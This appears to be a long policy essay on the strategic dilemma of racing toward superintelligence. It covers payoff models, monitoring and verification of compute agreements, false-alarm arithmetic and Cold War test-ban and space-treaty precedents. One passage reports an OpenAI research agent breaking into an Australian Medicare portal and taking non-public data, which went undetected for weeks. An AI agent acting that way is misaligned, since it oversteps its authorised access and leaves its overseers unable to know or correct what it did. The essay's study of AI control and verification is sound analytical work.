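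Other researchers have found that shared danger can support cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds the accumulating risks of misuse and misaligned AI to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. In Sytsma and Moon's model, however, fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that cares only about arriving first will still cheat unless it expects its rival to catch it.

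### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the most developed case that racing defeats its own purpose. Advocates of a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states know this and put their survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument, then argue that if they are true, a race is extremely dangerous even for the leading state.

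The leading state would first have to avoid war with a rival that might attack to stop it. Secrecy would not solve this, because a rival that could spy on the project could steal the results and keep pace, while one that couldn't would have more reason to attack. A race would also worsen existing disputes, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

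The leader would then have to keep control of what it built. Katzke and Futerman point out that slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so only a very fast leap would bring a decisive advantage. A fast leap also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, and a race draws money and people away from that work. So V and q tend to rise together in the simple model, and a government can't assume that a huge prize comes with a small risk.

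Even a controlled superintelligence could end American democracy. The company, project leader or agency in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their table reverses these two payoffs. With the payoffs in the text, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

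That inference depends heavily on the score of 0 for being at an adversary's mercy, which they themselves describe as a worst-case outcome for a state. If that outcome scores −50 instead, a state has to be 86% sure that its rival will hold back before holding back makes sense. If a mutual race is also terrible and scores −30, the state has to be 71% sure. The situation may still be a trust dilemma, but restraint would take much more trust than their example suggests.

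They also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence anyway. The United States believes that it has a 90% chance of keeping control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. It prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance, so it goes ahead. Many American officials might see the choice this way, and the argument for restraint gives them no reason to hold back until something lowers that 20%.

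The threat to democracy may not deter the people who decide whether to race, either. Most citizens would lose from extreme concentration of power, but a leader who expected to control the superintelligence might see it as a gain.

Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, treats the conflict as a moral one between leaders' special duties to their own citizens and everyone's reason to prevent grave harm to anybody. Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders should weigh national advantage only within that limit. This seems to forbid gambling with human survival to improve the odds against China. But a leader who believes that China will take the same gamble can reply that refusing it doesn't make anyone safer.

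### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, doubts that AI will shift power as far as these arguments assume. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would give a state neither a reliable way to destroy a well-run nuclear arsenal in one strike nor a perfect defence. The attacker couldn't rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, act unpredictably, keep systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads. Even a state with enormous economic and conventional military superiority couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

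Barnett and Scher think racing would probably be disastrous, and they also list turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage among the hard problems an American national project would face. The Cipher Brief article goes further and denies that any single AI threshold confers a decisive advantage. It predicts that the economic gains will go to the first country to spread AI through its industries. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a country that handles AI accidents well could overtake the one that won the initial sprint.

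Fearon's argument is strong for AI that roughly matches human experts, but weaker for superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a way to speed up all future military invention. Countermeasures known today might not stop a weapon that nobody has thought of. But the defender would also have AI, and an attacker would have to be nearly certain of success before risking its cities.

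If Fearon is right, V is smaller and a state gives up less by holding back. With V = 2 and K = 50, a state acting alone should refuse the bid at any risk above 4%. Its rivals would also have less to fear from its projects and less reason to attack them. A ban on bids would then be easier to agree on but less necessary as protection against conquest, though the danger of losing control might remain. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, which calls for different rules.

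But governments will act on what they believe. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on leaders' expectations, so fear of an AI-enabled first strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is impossible. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller and David Frelinger warn that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race is dangerous. The worst case for a norm is a government that is confident of a decisive advantage and not worried about losing control, because it thinks V is large and q is small.

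### Who gains inside each country?

The American projects most likely to produce superintelligence belong to companies. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories have most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of those models' strengths and weaknesses, which makes the laboratories indispensable to governments. A government that promised restraint would have to impose it on firms whose help and advice it needed.

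Those firms' investors can lose only the money they put in, while the rest of the damage falls on everyone else. If V and K are both 10 for an investor, the bid looks worthwhile at any risk up to 50%, compared with 17% for a state with K = 50. Human extinction would kill investors too, but each can reason that a competitor will build superintelligence anyway. Miles Brundage writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

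A company's bid for superintelligence can alarm foreign governments even if Washington isn't behind it. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have won US defence awards with a ceiling of $200 million. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's ability as an extension of American power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. An American promise that covered only government projects would not reassure foreign governments.

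Chinese companies have commercial interests of their own. The Cipher Brief article reports that Zhipu gets over 60% of its revenue from helping businesses use AI, and MiniMax gets about 70% from selling access to its models abroad. Neither needs superintelligence to earn that money. But customers move to better models, so a firm that stopped improving its models could lose business quickly. Investors who paid for growth would also object.

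Ordinary people would also give something up. AI might speed up medical research, and a ban on the most capable systems could delay some cures. Patients would know what they were waiting for, and politicians would find it hard to take credit for preventing a catastrophe that voters never saw.

### What could make holding back worth more?

The simplest way to reduce what a state gives up by holding back is to limit as little AI development as possible. Katzke and Futerman think that arms control for AI in general would fail because AI's military and civilian uses are so alike and so widespread. They expect arms control for superintelligence to be easier, since it doesn't exist yet and no economy depends on it. A narrow limit would let companies keep most of their present revenue and patients get most of the medical benefits. But it works only if states can tell an attempt to build superintelligence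 from the next ordinary model, and the proposed thresholds do that badly.

States could also share the benefits of permitted AI, for example by guaranteeing each other access to the best models or to medical discoveries. V is what a successful bid would add compared with holding back, so making restraint more rewarding lowers V. If shared benefits lowered V from 10 to 6, with K still at 50, a state acting alone would refuse the bid once the risk reached 11%, instead of 17%. Mueller includes technology-sharing among the rewards that could make a rival prefer the status quo to an attack.

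The follower would gain most from benefit sharing, which the leader would have to provide. A promise to share the benefits of superintelligence later is also no more credible than a promise not to misuse it, because the winner could simply stop sharing. States could instead deliver benefits early and in instalments, but the most valuable thing Washington could offer Beijing now is advanced chips, which China could use in its own bid for superintelligence. Barnett and Scher nonetheless list benefit sharing among the mechanisms that need research.

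AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, avoids the problem by eliminating any large lead, so nobody has to trust a winner. Humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. States also deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". But the plan requires the United States to give up the advantage that its export controls are meant to protect, and public research would help a secret project as much as an open one.

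Sytsma and Moon recommend instruments that tie what a state receives after AGI arrives to how it behaved beforehand. They want governments to develop these instruments early, while the threat of detection and punishment can still support them. Such an instrument could deter a state that expects to lead but still need other states. It would do little to deter a state that expects to dominate the others, because nobody could make that state accept the penalty.

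Companies need reasons of their own to comply. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards for distinguishing military from civilian AI. Members could charge governments higher prices, keep access to lucrative markets and get public help with the cost of compliance. Similar rewards could give firms a reason to support a ban on superintelligence, though the proposal itself is not one.

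### Keeping the options open

A government may not know how large V, q and p are. RAND has proposed a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States in this position, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises. It identifies five main uncertainties:

- how soon AI becomes too dangerous for its benefits to justify;
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably;
- whether states can cooperate on restraint;
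- whether one of them can gain a decisive advantage;
- whether technology controls can suppress a rival's programme.

The answers favour very different policies, from American dominance to a verified global moratorium, so RAND advises Washington to spend money now so that it can choose between them later. That includes learning what frontier systems at home and abroad can do, building technology to verify any future agreements, and preparing emergency plans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy is closest to another strategy on RAND's list, acceleration, which relies on markets and competition to produce safety as a by-product.

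The simple model supports spending to learn q. Suppose a president thinks q is equally likely to be 5% or 30%. With V = 10 and K = 50, the bid is worth 7 if q is 5% and −8 if it is 30%. The average is −0.5, so he should refuse the bid. If he could learn q before deciding, he would bid only if it was 5%, and the choice would be worth 3.5 on average. But a rival that feared an American victory would not welcome this strategy, because it leaves that victory possible.

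Waiting also has greater drawbacks than the strategy's name suggests if development continues at full speed in the meantime. In Sytsma and Moon's model, restraint becomes harder to enforce as AGI approaches, so a moratorium becomes less feasible while a bid becomes more attractive. Beijing would also have trouble telling whether Washington was keeping its options open or preparing to win, particularly since the strategy's stated purpose includes securing American geopolitical advantage. Washington could make its intentions clearer by starting with the verification technology, which is of little use to a state that intends to race.

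## Could each side see whether the other complied?

A government that promises not to build superintelligence will want to know whether its rival is keeping the same promise. MAIM requires similar knowledge, because a state can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. Both depend on observability, meaning how well a state can learn, by any means, what a rival's AI projects are doing. The largest datacentres are hard to hide, but finding one is much easier than telling from outside what its chips are working on.

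### What shows from outside

Training a frontier model takes a lot of electricity, as well as large buildings and a lot of cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller datacentres are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more candidates to search.

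Epoch AI has catalogued frontier datacentres using permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the facilities it has identified house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large, conspicuous sites, so a government with spies and better satellites could probably find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though a chip's owner doesn't always reveal its location. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Half a million chips would fill fifty sites of 10,000 each.

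New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored datacentre, states would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

That search would become harder the longer states waited. Suppose a bid for superintelligence now took 100,000 chips. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year (Ho and colleagues' central estimate), the same training run would take about 17,000 chips after one year and 2,800 after two. Satellites might miss a run that small. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement, yet they find that existing proposals focus more on monitoring declared chips.

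### What stays hidden

Even a complete list of datacentres would not reveal new algorithms or the models that companies keep for their own use. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and, according to OpenAI, solve hundreds of open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI did not name the model or publish the prompts.

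Some of the results may be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had proofs in a form that a computer can check. Even if many of the others are wrong, the public learned what the model could do only because OpenAI chose to announce it. In September the company had claimed more than 100 solved problems without naming them. A foreign spy inside OpenAI might have found out earlier, but satellite images would not have revealed the model's abilities.

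The electricity supply would not have revealed much either. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average published result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product it sells to the public. From outside the datacentre, that work would be hard to distinguish from customers' questions. A test of a model's ability to do AI research could be just as hard to detect, and governments would have more reason to worry about that than about mathematics.

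### The observability critique of MAIM

In his 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM requires states to see more of each other's progress than they can. He thinks its proponents rely too heavily on compute, chips and datacentres as signs of progress, when a breakthrough could come from a new algorithm, a new architecture or a way of learning from less data. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than American frontier models, and senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

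A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it and leaders to decide what to do. Intelligence agencies would have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold thinks this is easier for China, because American companies have weak security and Chinese ones work closely with a secretive state. But Chinese companies often publish their models, which Americans can examine. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted inspection could help if development becomes more dispersed, but Arnold objects that the tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late.

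Spying can make matters worse. A spy who learns how far a rival has got can also steal its methods, and the rival can't easily tell which the spy came to do. The rival might respond with more secrecy or with false information that makes its projects look less advanced.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Arnold also worries that it might overlook a new architecture and let a real bid succeed. Because a state could lose its independence if it missed a real bid, a frightened government may prefer to risk attacking by mistake. Its rival can foresee this and may decide to attack first.

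To repair MAIM, he proposes that states track algorithms, architectures and data efficiency as well as hardware, along with talent and energy, and set clear thresholds for action. Better indicators would help, but the ones he adds are among the hardest to observe. A better algorithm may fit in a few pages of code, which makes it harder to detect than a large datacentre.

A foreign government would also have to judge from a distance what even the developers can't reliably predict. MIRI notes that it would have to interpret what spies learn about the developers' opinions. If the forbidden step is fully automated AI research, MIRI doubts that any state could watch closely enough or respond fast enough.

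Barnett and Scher define breakout time as how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Rivals must be able to detect and stop the attempt within that time. They could monitor each other more closely, or lengthen the breakout time by dismantling datacentres, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher also suggest banning datacentres in bunkers or on submarines, which would make secret projects harder. If AI can already automate AI research, however, breakout might be quick even with little hardware. States might then have to delete their most capable models, and they would have no easy way to prove they had done so.

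Hendrycks and Khoja tell Arnold, as they tell their other critics, that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, not from MAIM. They also expect a recursion to last long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. They think an opaque, fortified race would be more likely to cause panic. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

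Rejecting MAIM would not make anyone's projects easier to see, but a government that has promised to sabotage any bid for superintelligence it detects will find it harder to wait for better evidence.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if the event it is meant to detect is rare. In this hypothetical example, a bid for superintelligence is under way in 2% of periods. The system detects 90% of bids but raises an alarm in 5% of periods without a bid. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 periods.

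| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid under way | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No bid | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, are real. A government that answered every alarm with sabotage would attack an innocent project almost three times out of four. If each period were a month, it would make this mistake about once every 20 months.

A state that never made a bid for superintelligence would have a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm within a year. Complying would still be safer than cheating, because a bid would have a 90% chance of setting off the alarm in any given month. But the threat of sabotage works only if complying keeps a state safe, and with this many false alarms it would not.

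A government could wait for a second warning from an independent source. If that source were as accurate as the first, about 87% of double alarms would be real, and a compliant state's yearly risk would fall to 3%. But the government would catch only 81% of bids and would lose time waiting. The two sources also might not be independent, because a stockpile of chips could mislead both the satellite analyst and the spy in the same way. A single source that still caught 90% of bids would need to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of its alarms to be real.

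The right standard depends on how governments respond to an alarm. If they respond with a phone call or an inspection, 49 false alarms are a nuisance that two governments could probably tolerate. The same warning system would be dangerous if each alarm led to a cyberattack on a datacentre.

### Methods of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of how states could check on each other. It sets out two tasks for inspectors: checking that the work a state declares is allowed and accurately described, and checking that the state is not doing undeclared work in known or hidden datacentres. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, of which one is built into chips, two use devices attached to chips, and three rely on people. The table includes these layers along with other common proposals.

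| Method | What it would do | Readiness in 2025–26 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and location checks | Record who owns each chip and confirm where it is | Feasible for new chips, since few factories make them | Misses existing chips that nobody declares |
| On-chip records | Have chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some of the security features are common, but not secure enough against a determined state | A state may not trust the chip's supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
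| Network taps | Copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Early designs | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power sensors | Check whether electricity use fits the declared work | Laboratory tests | A developer might disguise training as something else |
| Network limits | Slow the connections between groups of chips, so that they can't easily train a large model together | Proposals | Better training methods might need less communication |
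| Datacentre inspections | Put people and tamper-proof cameras on site | Possible with existing technology | Needs consent, and exposes secrets |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Encourage staff to report violations, or question them | Could start soon | Depends on loyalty and on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Hard for third parties to verify |

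A location check could time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, though not what the chip is doing.

The devices that would show whether each side complied are still at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's network traffic for both sides to check later. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, including during training hidden inside work declared as serving users. That is the right kind of trick to test, but laboratory results may not hold in a datacentre with tens of thousands of chips.

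Cloud companies already record which chips their customers use, for how long and with how much power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that software can use these records to distinguish training from other work when the provider cooperates. But a state making a secret bid for superintelligence would probably disguise its training and spread it over several providers. Nobody has systematically tested the software against disguised training, and spreading training over several providers makes the software less accurate.

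*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concedes that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argues that physical access to datacentres can often substitute for them. If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a declared datacentre are doing, they can have the operator switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the reliable last resort, but it would interrupt any ordinary business using the same chips, so governments would be reluctant to agree to it.

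Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them among the measures states could adopt soonest. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Intelligence recursion could make them less effective, because a project in which AI did most of the research might need only a small, carefully chosen staff.

Baker and colleagues think that each layer of verification, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all of them. Suppose three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation. Together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. Inspectors would need a way to investigate an alarm from one method before treating it as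 proof.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and the attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. They survey only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on people, satellites and physical access, and would do little to detect small projects.

### Would the developers know themselves?

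Many of these methods compare what a developer declares with what its chips do, which helps only if the developer knows what its systems have done. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays from government documents:

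- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into the portal.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after reviewing records of billions of runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the government agency responsible for Medicare.
- On 19 September, the prime minister's office heard about it.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to document the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

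OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The breach was also an accident, whereas people running a deliberate bid for superintelligence would know about it. But the case suggests that a company could honestly declare that none of its systems had done anything forbidden, then discover two months later that it was wrong. If an intelligence recursion took only a few months, much of it could be over by then. The incident channel between the United States and China has the same limitation, since Washington can't warn Beijing about something OpenAI hasn't noticed.

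OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. Kwon told the hearing that the company now watches training in real time and had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But its search of older records, around 50 petabytes of data, was using about 7,000 chips and costing more than $500,000 a day. Foreign inspectors would struggle to audit records on that scale without the company's help.

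### Inspection data is also targeting data

More openness would make cheating easier to detect, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement must reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement.

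They model one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Let S be what the two states together gain from an agreement, G what the cheat would gain by succeeding rather than being punished, and k the cost of trying. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. Leaving aside the discounting of future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if

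[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose when the other state finds out, either by catching the effort or by seeing it succeed. The right side is the temptation to cheat. With invented values of S = 10, k = 1, λ = 0.1 and G = 60, monitoring must catch at least 44% of secret efforts, or 89% if G rises to 100. A successful bid for superintelligence might be worth far more than any ordinary weapon, so the monitoring would have to be very good. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can also miss cheating but never raises a false alarm, which makes their conditions easier to meet than they would be for AI.

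Coe and Vaynman's second requirement limits how open a state can be. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did this because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war.

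The trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets is worse when inspectors must look closely and when the site holds other secrets. Inspectors would have to look closely at AI datacentres, because the same chips can run permitted and forbidden work. It helps that American datacentres belong to civilian companies, but they hold valuable models and customers' data, and some may do military work. China's government is more secretive, so it might feel it had more to lose from letting inspectors in.

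The threat of sabotage makes the trade-off worse. Coe and Vaynman say inspectors might gather intelligence for targeting, and under MAIM the inspecting state has already said it may attack the site. An inspector checking whether a datacentre is training a forbidden model could also learn how its power and cooling work and which software controls its chips. In the simple model of deterrence, inspections would raise both d, the chance of detecting a bid, and s, the chance that sabotage then works. MAIM's proponents might welcome this, since they want projects to be visible and vulnerable. But a compliant state could still set off a false alarm, and its openness would make the resulting attack more effective.

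The locations of the largest datacentres are fairly easy to find, so declaring them would give away little. A complete chip registry would reveal more, because it would also list the small sites that satellites miss, and a state might be counting on those to survive an attack. Baker and colleagues favour devices that would analyse a datacentre's work without exposing its models, data or code. These could make verification much less revealing, provided that both governments trusted whoever built them. But they are among the methods furthest from being ready, and on-site inspection, which is possible now, exposes the most.

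## When has unspoken restraint between rivals been written down?

The Soviet Union was at least as reluctant to admit foreign inspectors as any AI power is today, yet it reached several lasting agreements with the United States. Most covered things each country could monitor without entering the other's territory. Some also wrote down restraint that both sides already practised, which makes them the closest precedents for codifying restraint on superintelligence.

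### Nuclear tests

The first hydrogen bombs made nuclear testing a public issue. An American test at Bikini atoll in March 1954 released about 15 megatons, nearly twice the predicted yield, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks on a ban began in 1955 and soon stalled over verification, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued in 1956 that inspectors were unnecessary because other countries would detect any nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that they could be sure of detecting only the largest.

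In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but kept the right to resume if the other nuclear powers didn't stop too. The United States and Britain kept testing through the summer, then offered to suspend their tests for a year once negotiations opened at the end of October, which gave all three countries a reason to hurry. Stephen Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* (2025) describes an experiment that had to be finished before the pause, in which an American task force secretly exploded three nuclear weapons high above the Earth between 27 August and 6 September. The Soviet Union declared itself released from its pledge and tested until 3 November.

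None of the three countries tested again for almost three years, but they never signed a common text, and each attached its own conditions. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. The Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the West did. In May 1961 it added that French tests might force it to test, although France had never joined the pause. France, the United States and Britain carried out no tests that summer, but the Soviet Union resumed on 1 September, and the United States followed two weeks later.

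CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes the difficulties in the talks to doubts about verification, domestic demands to resume testing, and each side's wish to beat the other in public opinion. The moratorium also restricted only explosions. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb in history, at about 50 megatons, which its engineers had begun working on before the pause ended. A pause in training large AI models would have the same weakness if researchers could use it to prepare the next run.

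Underground tests were the main obstacle to a treaty, because their shock waves resemble those of earthquakes. Experts from both blocs proposed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, and agreed that inspectors would still have to visit some sites. New American data then showed that the recommended methods were worse at telling explosions from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year, while the United States lowered its minimum to seven. Buono attributes the Soviet resistance partly to fear that inspectors would discover how far the Soviet arsenal lagged behind the American one. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe had the same effect here as it later had in Iraq.

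The two sides avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In June 1963 President Kennedy pledged that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where both governments trusted their own detectors. He had rejected a similar Western offer the year before. Negotiators finished the treaty, which provides for no inspectors, in ten days. The three governments signed it in Moscow on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October.

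The treaty bans every nuclear explosion in those places, including explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. American officials explained that if peaceful explosions were allowed, somebody would have to distinguish them from weapons tests. Because they are banned too, a country watching for violations needs to know only whether a bomb went off and where.

None of the three original parties tested in the atmosphere again. France and China refused to sign, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. The Soviet Union and the United States went on testing underground until the early 1990s, so the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to stop them developing new warheads. If a rule on superintelligence covered only what satellites can see, the most worrying research might similarly move to places the rule didn't cover.

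### Bombs in orbit

In the late 1950s American officers and engineers discussed satellites that could drop nuclear bombs. Neither superpower had put one in orbit when Canada proposed a ban in the spring of 1962. Kennedy's advisers wanted to oppose the ban because it included no inspections. Buono reports that Kennedy asked them to consider instead a declaration of intent that each side would check with its own equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that this would set a bad precedent and give the Soviets a "free period" for secret development, but Kennedy overruled them that October.

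By then his administration had begun to say in public what the United States would not do. In a speech on 5 September 1962, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but would not hesitate to follow if the Soviets did. American officials took this offer of mutual restraint to Soviet representatives on 17 October, the day after the Cuban missile crisis began, but made no progress because the Soviets wanted the United States to give up its foreign bases in return.

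The crisis frightened both governments into taking arms control more seriously. On 19 September 1963 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that his country was ready for a ban. He no longer mentioned the bases. The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said the United States had no intention of orbiting such weapons either. On 17 October the General Assembly adopted resolution 1884 without a vote. The resolution, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), welcomes both statements and calls on all states to refrain from putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the moon or anywhere else in space.

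The resolution gave the two statements a shared wording, though neither government had signed anything. American officials were already treating the matter as a bilateral deal. The State Department's list of that month's records, *October 1963*, includes a top-secret discussion of a "U.S.–Soviet arrangement" from nine days before the Assembly acted.

The superpowers submitted draft treaties on the same day in June 1966. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force that October, made the 1963 resolution's prohibition legally binding. According to FAS's *Outer Space Treaty*, Washington had accepted the resolution without verification because it expected its tracking systems to detect launches and objects in orbit. Those systems could not show what a satellite was carrying. Similarly, an observer may be able to see a large datacentre but not tell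 what it is being used for.

This uncertainty did little harm because a bomb in orbit had little military use. Missiles on the ground were more accurate. Gilpatric called an orbital bomb "just not a rational military strategy", and the CIA expected it in 1962 to have minimal military value in the near term. In Coe and Vaynman's model, with the same invented values as before, no monitoring is needed if successful cheating is worth 20 or less, because the cheat expects to lose more than it gains once its success becomes obvious.

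Buono relates that Schelling put the outcry against orbital bombs down to "intellectual laziness" and thought such weapons might even discourage a surprise attack. Space was a conspicuous place to draw a line, though bombs there were perhaps not especially dangerous.

The Soviet Union soon came close to violating the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. From 1961 it developed a missile that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circuit, so that it could approach the United States from the south and avoid the early-warning radars. When American officials disclosed the tests in 1967, they chose not to call them a violation, since the missiles did not complete an orbit and probably carried no warheads. The officials could let the matter pass because the missile hardly changed the balance of power. A government that saw a rival just short of intelligence recursion would find it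 much harder to do so.

The treaty has outlasted the Soviet Union but is under some strain. In 2024 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that would have affirmed the treaty's obligations, according to the United Nations record of the debate that followed.

### Spy satellites and missile defence

The Soviet Union at first treated any foreign surveillance from overhead as a violation of its sovereignty. It rejected Eisenhower's proposal for mutual aerial inspection in 1955, shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and then complained that reconnaissance satellites were espionage too. Buono finds that it dropped this objection in the summer of 1963. Its own spy satellites had become useful, and its leaders were realising that secrecy hurt them by leading the Americans to overestimate Soviet strength. Each country stopped contesting the other's satellites without any agreement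 requiring it to, and by about 1970 Time magazine could describe the result as a de facto "open skies" policy.

Satellites then made it possible to limit missile defences. A country that could shoot down most incoming missiles might attack first, expecting to survive a weakened retaliation. Its rival would probably respond by building more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, banned nationwide missile defences and limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each. Both countries had more than a thousand land-based missiles, so even if all 200 interceptors had each destroyed one, at least 800 would have got through. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country.

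The treaty thus kept both populations exposed to nuclear attack, but this is not written in its text. The preamble refers to curbing the arms race and reducing the risk of war. No leader had to tell his own citizens that he had promised to leave them undefended, or acknowledge a rival's right to destroy them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest understandings against fortifying datacentres, which would follow this precedent.

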